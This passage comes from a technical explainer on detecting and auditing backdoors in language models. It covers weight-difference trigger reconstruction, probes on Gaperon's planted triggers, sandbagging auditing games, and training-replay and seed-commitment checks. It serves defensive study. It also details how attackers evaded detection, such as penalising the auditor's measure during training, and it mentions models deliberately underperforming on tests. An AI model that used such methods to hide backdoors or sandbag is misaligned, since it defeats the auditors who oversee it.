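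Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 21%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, since 0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05. Suppose a hub has 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, and the scanner's real false-alarm rate is 5%. It would flag about nine of the backdoored models and about 500 clean ones. But the scanner also returns candidate triggers, so an auditor can try them and dismiss a false alarm if nothing happens.

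Some methods find only the general topic of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that reproduced one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor. This would give an auditor a useful lead, but not proof that the model had a backdoor.

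Detection also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that trigger reconstruction, and classifiers trained to recognise poisoned models, did much worse when this training was either more or less intensive than in standard benchmarks. High benchmark scores may therefore not predict how well a detector works against an attacker who chooses different settings.

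### Comparing weights with a trusted version

An auditor who has a clean earlier version of the model can look for the trigger in the weights that changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this without running the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a two-word phrase at the start of the question made the model agree with the user. Other phrases shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so a test couldn't succeed just by detecting that some openings were special.

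The auditor needs the base model from which the suspect was made, five clean fine-tunes of that base, and another clean fine-tune as a reference. The method subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's to get a matrix of differences, Δ*W*, for each part of the network it examines. It then asks how strongly those differences act on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert.$$

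Here *x*(*k*) represents the token as it reaches that layer. The auditor measures it once, on the base model. If a part of the network has several such matrices, the method averages the results.

A large value of σ isn't suspicious by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the average for clean fine-tunes, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, *s*:

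$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The table shows two made-up tokens. The raw measurement picks token B, but token A has changed far more than clean training would explain.

| Token | σ in the suspect | Clean average μ | Clean standard deviation *s* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

This correction is essential. In a test on three triggers, the method found all of them with it and none without it.

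The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token that consists only of letters and has at least three. Khilar fixed these rules before creating the final test triggers. The reported token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a 360-million-parameter model and six in GPT-2-medium. For the 360-million-parameter model, the method selected from 49,152 tokens.

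The same scores can simply flag a model as suspicious. This initially gave false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained with a smaller step size than the others. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are even weaker evidence about false alarms than Microsoft's 13.

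Khilar also tried to defeat the method by changing how the attacker trains the model.

| What the attacker did | Trigger found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged, then filled them with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
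| Penalised the auditor's measurement during training | 0 of 2 |

When the attacker filled the unchanged layers with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time in all eight models. Copying changes from a real clean fine-tune hid the trigger as well as the noise did, but destroyed the backdoor in four of eight cases.

The penalty is the more serious problem for a defender. It adds the size of the trigger's σ to the training loss, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping σ small. The attack worked at all four penalty strengths Khilar tried, without reducing the backdoor's success or the model's accuracy. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. An auditor could take one candidate from each part, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

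Finding the trigger this way doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor.

The method also needs a clean base model, which is a big limitation. If the base already contains the backdoor, so do the supposedly clean fine-tunes, and subtracting their weights removes most of the evidence. The method therefore can't be relied on to catch a backdoor planted in pretraining or by the supplier of the base model. It would also miss a backdoor hidden in the architecture, because detecting one requires inspecting the model's graph.

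It isn't clear whether comparing weights would work on large models either. Khilar tested nothing above 500 million parameters. Lelle used a simpler measure of how unevenly an adapter's weights had changed, and it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65), compared with 50% for guessing. At that size, the random seed affected the weights more than the amount of poison did.

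### Watching the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which linear probes detected when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

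This is a good result, but it doesn't show that a probe could find a backdoor before someone triggers it. The probe responds when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one in advance. An AUC also doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any one threshold. Matsuoka cautions that the signal may be different in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

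Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, is a more realistic case for researchers to study. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining and openly documented them. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for the parts of Gaperon that respond to these triggers. They ran the model on text with a real trigger and on text with a fake Latin phrase. They copied the activity of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run. If this made the French or German continuation more likely, the head was carrying information about the trigger.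 They used a similar test to find the heads that help the model continue ordinary text in the right language.

For each trigger, they compared the ten most important heads with the ten most important for ordinary language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes. Each set contained ten heads, so the sets shared between three and six heads (3/17 ≈ 0.18 and 6/14 ≈ 0.43). The index expected by chance would be below 0.01.

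The backdoor therefore uses some of the same attention heads as ordinary French or German text, so a detector that looks for strange, isolated activity could miss it. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads already known to control a behaviour. Disabling those heads would be a risky way to remove the backdoor, because the model also needs them for normal text. The evidence that the shared heads matter is weaker for French, since disabling them had no significant effect in the two larger models.

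*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, May 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the pieces of the trigger at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle of the network to the last of the 32 layers, which makes French words more likely.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. With the trigger, they showed almost no sign of French through most of the middle and later layers, then suddenly switched to French at the last one. But the signal was present all along. When the researchers replaced the activity at the trigger's last token with activity from a prompt that had common English words in place of the trigger, about 95% of the shift towards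 French disappeared at all three layers where they tried this.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that normally separates French from English. They have weaker evidence for this than for the probes missing the signal, because they also found that the model has no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29.

The two findings are mostly compatible. Lasnier and colleagues found that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads most clearly shared between the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes miss the signal. The model may represent the trigger separately at first, then process it with its ordinary language components near the end. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Kulumba and colleagues found that attention in those late layers had little effect.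 The studies used different replacement inputs and measured the output differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

An auditor therefore has to probe the right layer for the planted behaviour. A probe for French in the middle of Gaperon would detect English, while one at the last layer would work but give hardly any warning before the French text appeared. The probes for *Sleeper Agents* did much better, so success with one backdoor doesn't reliably predict success with another.

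In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke Gaperon's activations down further with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent them as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the feature that best detected the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.946. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

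An auditor would struggle to repeat this without knowing the trigger. The median F1 score was 0.32 when the autoencoders were trained on Gaperon's normal mixture, where about 0.02% of the examples contained triggers. It rose to 1 when the researchers increased that share to about 1%, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't add those examples.

Many features that detected the trigger also had little control over what the model wrote. Removing features from the attention heads rarely stopped the model from switching to French, but removing features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, lowered the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points. A defender may therefore be able to detect a backdoor in one part of a model but have to intervene in another.

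The Gaperon trigger is also fairly easy to set off by accident once someone has the right words, even in the wrong order. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the six possible orders of its three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. This fits Microsoft's finding that triggers are often flexible. But all three Gaperon studies started with a known trigger, so they don't show that an auditor could have found it.

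### Searching without knowing the answer

An auditing game tests whether people can find a problem without being told what it is. One team prepares models, some with a hidden behaviour, and another tries to tell which ones have it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game in which a single team of auditors tried to tell which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

Several methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, showed promise only after the game was over, when the auditors knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using these methods during the game. Because only one team did the auditing, it is also hard to separate the quality of a method from the team's skill, and ten models are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. According to the paper, people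 are still better than automated agents at this kind of detection.

AI companies have started to use internal monitoring anyway. Anthropic bases monitors for models in use on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company is building them partly because its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less.

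### What the undetectability proofs rule out

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues rule out a universal test. For the kinds of network they cover, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight. An auditor can't reconstruct the trigger either, because anyone who found it could detect the backdoor by trying it.

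But the proofs assume that the attacker constructs some of the weights directly. Someone who can only supply poisoned examples has to rely on training to build the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoned data can't plant a trigger that is too complicated for a network to learn to recognise. For example, it probably can't plant a backdoor that opens only for a valid digital signature, because training would have to teach the network to verify signatures. If the network can learn to recognise the trigger, Kaneko argues, someone who has the weights can reconstruct it.

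That doesn't give auditors a practical way to find planted behaviour. In Khilar's penalised models, the trigger was still visible in part of the network, but an auditor wouldn't have known which part to trust. The proofs apply only to tests of the finished model, so an auditor could still check how the weights were produced.

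## How can the training choices themselves be checked?

An auditor can check most training choices by having the developer commit to them in advance, then repeating parts of the training and comparing the results. This can expose tampering that no test of the finished model would reveal. But it shows only that the developer followed the declared choices, so if those include poisoned text, training will plant the backdoor and still pass the check.

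This kind of audit can catch Bogdanov and colleagues' hidden key, for example. An untampered first layer comes from a random number generator, so anyone with the seed and the generator can reproduce it. A layer with a planted key would differ from the regenerated one in almost every entry, so the auditor doesn't need to know the key or even suspect this type of backdoor.

### Comparing the architecture with a reviewed copy

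Someone first has to read one version of the model's definition closely. A program can then compare that version with the graph used in training and the graph running on the developer's servers. If the reviewed graph has 312 operations and the deployed one has 319, the reviewer has seven operations to explain, which is much easier than looking for a backdoor in an unfamiliar file.

Comparing hashes of the graph file is the quickest check, but harmless changes also alter the hash. For example, a new version of the export software may rename or reorder operations. If the hashes differ, the program should compare the operations, their connections and any stored constants, since a constant can hold the pattern used to detect a trigger.

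Compilers merge and rearrange operations, so a compiled model rarely matches the reviewed graph operation by operation. The developer should therefore also test the model after compiling it. Chen and colleagues' backdoor, for example, did nothing until the model was compiled. A graph checker like Küchler and colleagues' can prove that some models don't leak data between users, without needing a reviewed copy.

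### Fixing the seed in advance

A developer can commit to a seed without revealing it by publishing

$$c = H(\text{seed} \circ \text{salt})$$

before training starts. *H* is a hash function and ∘ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The salt is a long secret random number, which stops outsiders from finding the seed by hashing every likely value. After training, the developer reveals the seed and the salt, and the auditor recalculates *c*. It isn't feasible to find a different seed and salt that give the same hash.

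An attacker could still try many seeds in secret and commit to the most useful one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, remove most of this freedom by calculating the seed *s* from the training data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big).$$

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that they can run more than one experiment. Changing one letter in one document changes *s*, which changes all the starting weights and the whole data order. An attacker can't tailor poison to a particular order, because adding the poison changes the order.

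The choice of *r* still allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and trivial edits to the documents allow more. A developer could not realistically make enough tries to produce a layer with a planted key by luck. But a dishonest developer who can afford several training runs could keep whichever model suited them best. A public log of every run they start, including abandoned ones, would make this easier to notice.

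The developer can also take the seed from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The developer publishes a hash of the code and data, then uses the beacon's next number as the seed. No one, including the developer, can choose that number unless they control the beacon.

### What an unexplained seed can cost

Unexplained seeds can raise suspicion even if nobody has tampered with them. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve's parameters depend on a seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds that produced curves with a secret weakness.

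The question stayed open until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to timestamps. Valsorda (2026), who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, rebuilt the procedure and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its output 20 bytes at a time until a candidate gave a valid curve. For P-256, one of these curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

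That candidate was the second valid one, and nobody knows why the first went unused. About half of the valid seeds are missing from the standard in the same way. Valsorda therefore worked out how much room for choice the agency could have had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain 63,072,000 seconds. If it could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 valid candidates, it had

$$63{,}072{,}000 \times 16 \approx 1.01 \text{ billion} \approx 2^{29.9}$$

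options. The attack that critics had described could have used 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many, so this rules it out.

Most specialists trusted the curves despite the speculation, but Valsorda writes that it harmed confidence in sound cryptography. A note of the time and the program would have prevented most of it. An AI developer can spare auditors similar speculation by recording how they chose each seed. Using a conventional default such as 0 or 42 also leaves very little room for suspicion.

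The seed is useful only if the auditor also has the right generator. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. They built a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining exactly. Their generator calculates each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. An auditor can therefore check the millionth number without generating those before it, and will get the same value on any supported machine.

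An auditor with the seed and a clean copy of the generator could regenerate the random numbers and compare them with those used in training. This is a much stronger check than testing whether the numbers look random, and it would catch tampering like that of Dahiya and colleagues at the first bit that differed.

### Logging and replaying the data order

A committed seed also determines the data order if the data loader shuffles properly. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) looked for two shortcuts in public machine-learning code: shuffling only part of the data at a time, and grouping examples into batches and then shuffling the batches. They found one or the other in 2.6% of the ordinary training repositories they examined.

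Suppose a file contains documents a to f and each batch holds two. If the program forms batches before shuffling, the batches are always ab, cd and ef, and only their order changes. Whoever arranges the file therefore decides which documents share a batch. An attacker could put poisoned documents in a few batches or spread them across many, and Souly and colleagues found that this choice affected how quickly a backdoor faded.

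In one of Annamalai and colleagues' privacy tests, forming batches before shuffling made the measured privacy loss ten times as large as the theoretical guarantee. Careless shuffling can therefore break a privacy guarantee, but the study didn't cover backdoors, so it doesn't show how much such shuffling would help someone plant one.

To catch tampering with the order of the training data, the developer should record a hash of every example as the model receives it. The auditor then works out the correct order from the seed and compares it with the log. A missing or repeated example would expose the replacement attack that planted a backdoor in image classifiers. A tampered loader could write a false log, so the auditor also needs to repeat some of the training steps and confirm that the logged batches produce the recorded weights.

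Large training runs make this harder, because changing the number of chips usually changes the order of the data. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by numbering the passages of text in a single stream before dividing them among the chips. With *R* chips, chip number *m* mod *R* processes passage *m*. Passage 13 goes to chip 1 in a group of four and to chip 5 in a group of eight, but the model trains on it at the same step either way. An auditor with one machine can work through the same passages in sequence.

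### Tracing and filtering the data

Exact replay doesn't help if the declared data is already poisoned, so the data needs its own checks. A provenance record lists each document's source and collection date, the programs that filtered or rewrote it, and the model that wrote any synthetic text. If someone later discovers that an attacker controlled a website, the developer can look up every document from that site and every model trained on them. But the record can't show that a document is harmless.

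Filters try to find the harmful documents directly. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each fine-tuning example would change a language model's output layer. They calculate the example's gradient as a matrix and break it down into separate directions of change, with strengths *σ*₁ to *σ*ₖ. They then measure how evenly the strength is spread:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad \text{score} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j.$$

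Two directions with strengths 9 and 1 give a score of 0.47, while strengths of 5 and 5 give a score of 1. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to score higher than clean ones. They suggest that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one must also create a link between the trigger and the attacker's response.

The tests covered four attacks on each of four sets of questions, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoors never worked afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within two percentage points of its level without the filter.

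The filter also removed a lot of clean data. On one dataset, WebQA, it caught every poisoned example, but its F1 scores were only 70% to 73%. This means that for every 100 poisoned examples it removed, it also removed roughly 70 to 90 clean ones.

The test was also fairly easy. Every attack made the model add the same invitation to click a malicious link, which looks out of place at the end of an answer. An older filter missed about 11% of the poison on WebQA, yet the backdoors still failed completely. A false rule stated in ordinary technical prose, like the one Hu and colleagues used to plant a command in an agent, might not produce such an unusual gradient. The method also compares each example with what a pretrained model has already learned, so it isn't clear how well it would work early in pretraining.

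### Rewriting suspicious text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite every document before training, to try to destroy triggers and harmful content. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) do this with fine-tuning examples. For each example, their program finds similar ones in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide.

Rewriting with trusted examples cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7% across five attacks and four models, while rewriting without them cut it to 40.2%. The rewriting added 38.5% to the total running time in a small test on one model. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish how likely. A 30.7% success rate would still be very useful to an attacker.

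Rewriting works best when the poison depends on exact wording. A good rewrite preserves a document's meaning, so false claims can survive, as many did in Graf and colleagues' tests. Rewriting also turns the whole dataset into another model's output, so a developer has to trust that the new model won't pick up hidden traits from it.

### How much poison can a pipeline tolerate?

Some poisoned data may get past every filter, so it helps to know how much the training process can tolerate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, measure this by poisoning increasing amounts of their own data. The pipeline's resistance point is the amount of poisoned data at which the backdoor's success rate suddenly rises.

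The developer doesn't know which attack to expect, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a backdoor that should be easier to learn than any realistic one. Its trigger covers 5% to 10% of each input. A smaller or subtler trigger should need more poisoned examples, which would make the result a cautious estimate.

They then search for training settings that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy. The settings they found made models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor. In a dataset of 50,000 images, for example, raising the resistance point from 0.2% to 0.8% means an attacker would need 400 poisoned images instead of 100. If each account can supply at most 50 images, the attacker would need eight accounts instead of two.

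These settings use inductive bias as a defence by making the model less likely to learn rare patterns. The model could also learn legitimate rare cases less well, so the developer should check accuracy on small groups separately. The method also expresses its tolerance for poisoned data as a percentage, which could be misleading for large language models if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found.

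### Proofs of training data

Choi and colleagues combine several checks into what they call a proof of training data. The developer calculates the seed from the dataset, trains the model, and saves its weights at regular intervals as checkpoints. The developer then gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that it produces the reported starting weights and data order.

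Next, the auditor tests whether each checkpoint really came from training on the stated data. A model usually predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the auditor calculates

$$\text{memorisation}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

Memorisation of a passage is the model's loss on unseen text minus its loss on that passage, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then slowly fade. If it doesn't jump for most of the passages supposedly used between two checkpoints, the developer probably faked the checkpoint or skipped much of the data. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run.

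The auditor also looks for segments in which the weights changed by an unusual amount, and retrains those from the previous checkpoint. If *W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W* the reported result and *Ŵ* the auditor's result, the reproduction error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W} - W \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W} - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W - W_0 \rVert\big)}.$$

If both versions moved 10 units from *W*₀ and ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts small errors because rounding varies between computers.

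This is good at catching large lies, such as joining two training runs together and declaring only one of them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't spot a small amount of undeclared data, which is what an attacker would use to plant a backdoor. In their experiments with GPT-2, a segment contained about 490 million tokens, and the smallest secret addition they tested was 5% of that, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor contained 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of the smallest addition tested.

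The auditor also has to see the developer's private data, code and weights. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't calculate a seed from data that doesn't exist until the model produces it. That leaves out a large part of how companies now train assistants and agents.

### Getting the same answer on different hardware

The auditor could use a much stricter standard if an honest repeat of the training gave exactly the same weights. A single altered example would then cause a mismatch, provided that someone repeated the training step that used it. Ordinary training can't be relied on to give identical weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeated runs gave identical results on one type of graphics chip, but that different types of chip produced different models.

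Part of the reason, as with compilers, is that different chips do the same additions in different orders. They also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Suppose two chips keep only three significant digits and calculate 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. One rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51 before subtracting, and gets 0. The other rounds only at the end and gets 0.0029. Millions of such differences can make two training runs diverge from each other.

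One remedy is to calculate with extra precision and round away the digits that differ between chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, this made whole training runs match exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image classifier and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Two nearly equal numbers can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the auditor sometimes has to correct a value to match the developer's rounding.

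Donaghy and colleagues instead rewrote the operations so that every machine does the arithmetic in the same order and rounds at the same points. Where machines differ, all of them match the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the other machines do the same. Fixing the order makes training slower.

If a run can be replayed exactly, an auditor doesn't have to accept small errors that could hide an attack. But repeating a whole run is too expensive for most people. Donaghy and colleagues publish a checkpoint every 100 steps and want many volunteers to check different steps, so that together they cover the whole run. This will work only if enough people take part and someone tracks which steps they have checked.

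### Checking a random sample of steps

A customer who pays for fine-tuning may have only one auditor, who can check only some of the training steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the provider record a hash for every step and seal the whole record when training ends. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the record is sealed, because a provider who knew the choice in advance could behave honestly on those steps and cheat on the rest.

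To check a step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and trains forward. If there is a checkpoint every 20 steps, checking step 57 means starting from step 40 and repeating 17 steps. Besides the weights, the checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and the current step size, because a change to any of these can alter the steps that follow.

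If *k* of *N* steps are bad and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

If an auditor checks 10 randomly chosen steps in a run of 200, the chance of picking at least one bad step is 5% if the run contains one, 23% if it contains five and 41% if it contains ten. Repeating the steps that lead up to each selected one can raise the odds of finding a problem. But if only one step is bad, the auditor would have to select 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of picking it.

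Xia and colleagues try to improve these odds by checking more of the steps where the loss or the weights changed unusually. In fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, 9 of 15 steps with an altered step size fell into this group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. In tests on a smaller model, compared with ordinary random sampling, targeted sampling cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered step size, but took 38% longer when the bad steps were skipped updates that didn't look suspicious.

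These savings depend on the auditor already knowing how each kind of cheating affects the record, since Xia and colleagues used that knowledge to decide how many steps to check. A dishonest provider could also report smooth, ordinary-looking numbers. Repeating a misreported step would expose the false numbers, but the auditor might never select one.

### Repeating training at several providers

A customer with little computing power can check a cloud company's training by having other companies repeat parts of it. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide a training job into short pieces. One provider does the main run. At random points, the customer sends the same piece to other providers and measures how much the returned models differ.

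Honest providers return similar models because they have done the same work. A provider that also plants a backdoor has to change the weights in other ways, so its model should be further from the rest. In one experiment, half of the providers were malicious, each with a different backdoor, and the method correctly identified 99.6% of them. It also worked with as few as three providers.

The cost depends on how much of the job the customer repeats. If a job has 100 pieces and the customer has two extra providers repeat the same 10, the customer pays for 120 pieces. A provider that tampers with only one piece then has a 90% chance that the piece won't be compared, although one short piece may not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

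The method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. Shared inputs are a bigger problem for the method when it is used against the attacks in earlier sections. If the customer's dataset is poisoned, every honest provider's model will learn the backdoor and their outputs will match. The same could happen if all the providers install the same tampered library.

### What signatures and parts lists prove

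After training, the publisher can sign the model by hashing its files and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. This would reveal whether someone had replaced the weights on a model hub, or had taken over an old model's name and uploaded something else.

A publisher who plants a backdoor in a model can still sign it, and every check of the signature will succeed. The signature doesn't prove that the model is safe, that the publisher trained it as described, or that the data was clean. Signing the training record is more informative, because the publisher can't later change their account of the data, seeds and checkpoints without invalidating the signature. An auditor still has to repeat some of the training to find out whether the account is true.

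A bill of materials lists everything that went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with the version of each. With one for Composer 2, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that it was built on Kimi K2.5. After the PyTorch break-in of 2022, a developer with such lists could have found every training run that used the compromised package. But the publisher writes the list and can leave things out.

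In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to track where their AI training data comes from, verify it with hashes, and sign approved revisions. These precautions are sensible and cost very little compared with training. They protect data after the developer collects it, but can't reveal text that an attacker poisoned beforehand.

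### Auditing a small pretraining run

Suppose a developer wants to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The run has 10,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The training code gives exactly repeatable results, and the auditor has the budget to repeat 10% of the run.

Before training, the auditor reviews the architecture, the data loader and the list of software versions. The developer publishes a hash of all these and the dataset, then uses the next number published by a randomness beacon as the seed. During training, the developer records the hash of every batch and checkpoint, and logs every crash and restart. When the run ends, the developer seals the record, and a later number from the beacon determines which 10 of the 100 segments between checkpoints the auditor repeats.

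The auditor first regenerates the starting weights and compares the batch log with the order that the seed should produce. These checks cover the entire run and need almost no computing power. The auditor then repeats the ten segments to test whether the logged computation took place. If the developer tampered with 20 segments, the auditor has a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them. The chance falls to 42% for five segments and 10% for one.

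An attacker might need only one segment to hide the gibberish backdoor. A segment contains 200 million tokens, so the backdoor's 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.2% of it. To rule this out, the auditor would need nine partners, each repeating a different tenth of the run.

Even a complete replay of training would not reveal 250 poisoned documents that were already in the declared dataset. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 20 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and might not recognise it. To catch them, the developer has to rely on provenance records, filters and tests on the finished weights.

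| Choice | Possible tampering | Check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixed trigger detector | Compare training and deployed graphs with the reviewed copy | Reviewer may have missed a backdoor in the reviewed copy |
| Starting weights | Planted key, or units that never activate | Regenerate from the committed seed with a clean generator | Developer may hide abandoned runs |
| Data order | Reordered, repeated or omitted examples | Compare the batch log with the seed, then replay samples | False log entries in segments nobody replays |
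| Dropout | Attacker chooses which units to turn off | Regenerate the choices from the seed during replay | Segments nobody replays |
| Pretraining text | Poisoned documents, or a mixture that shifts behaviour | Provenance records, filters and a resistance test | Harmless-looking documents, and choices with no neutral standard |
| Training code | Altered loss calculation or data augmentation | Review the code, then replay with a separately built copy | A flaw that both copies share |
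| Computation | Undeclared data or edited weights | Exact replay of random segments | 90% chance of missing tampering in one segment |
| Delivered model | Swapped weights or altered graph | Match signed hashes to the final checkpoint and test the compiled model | A valid signature on a model with a backdoor |
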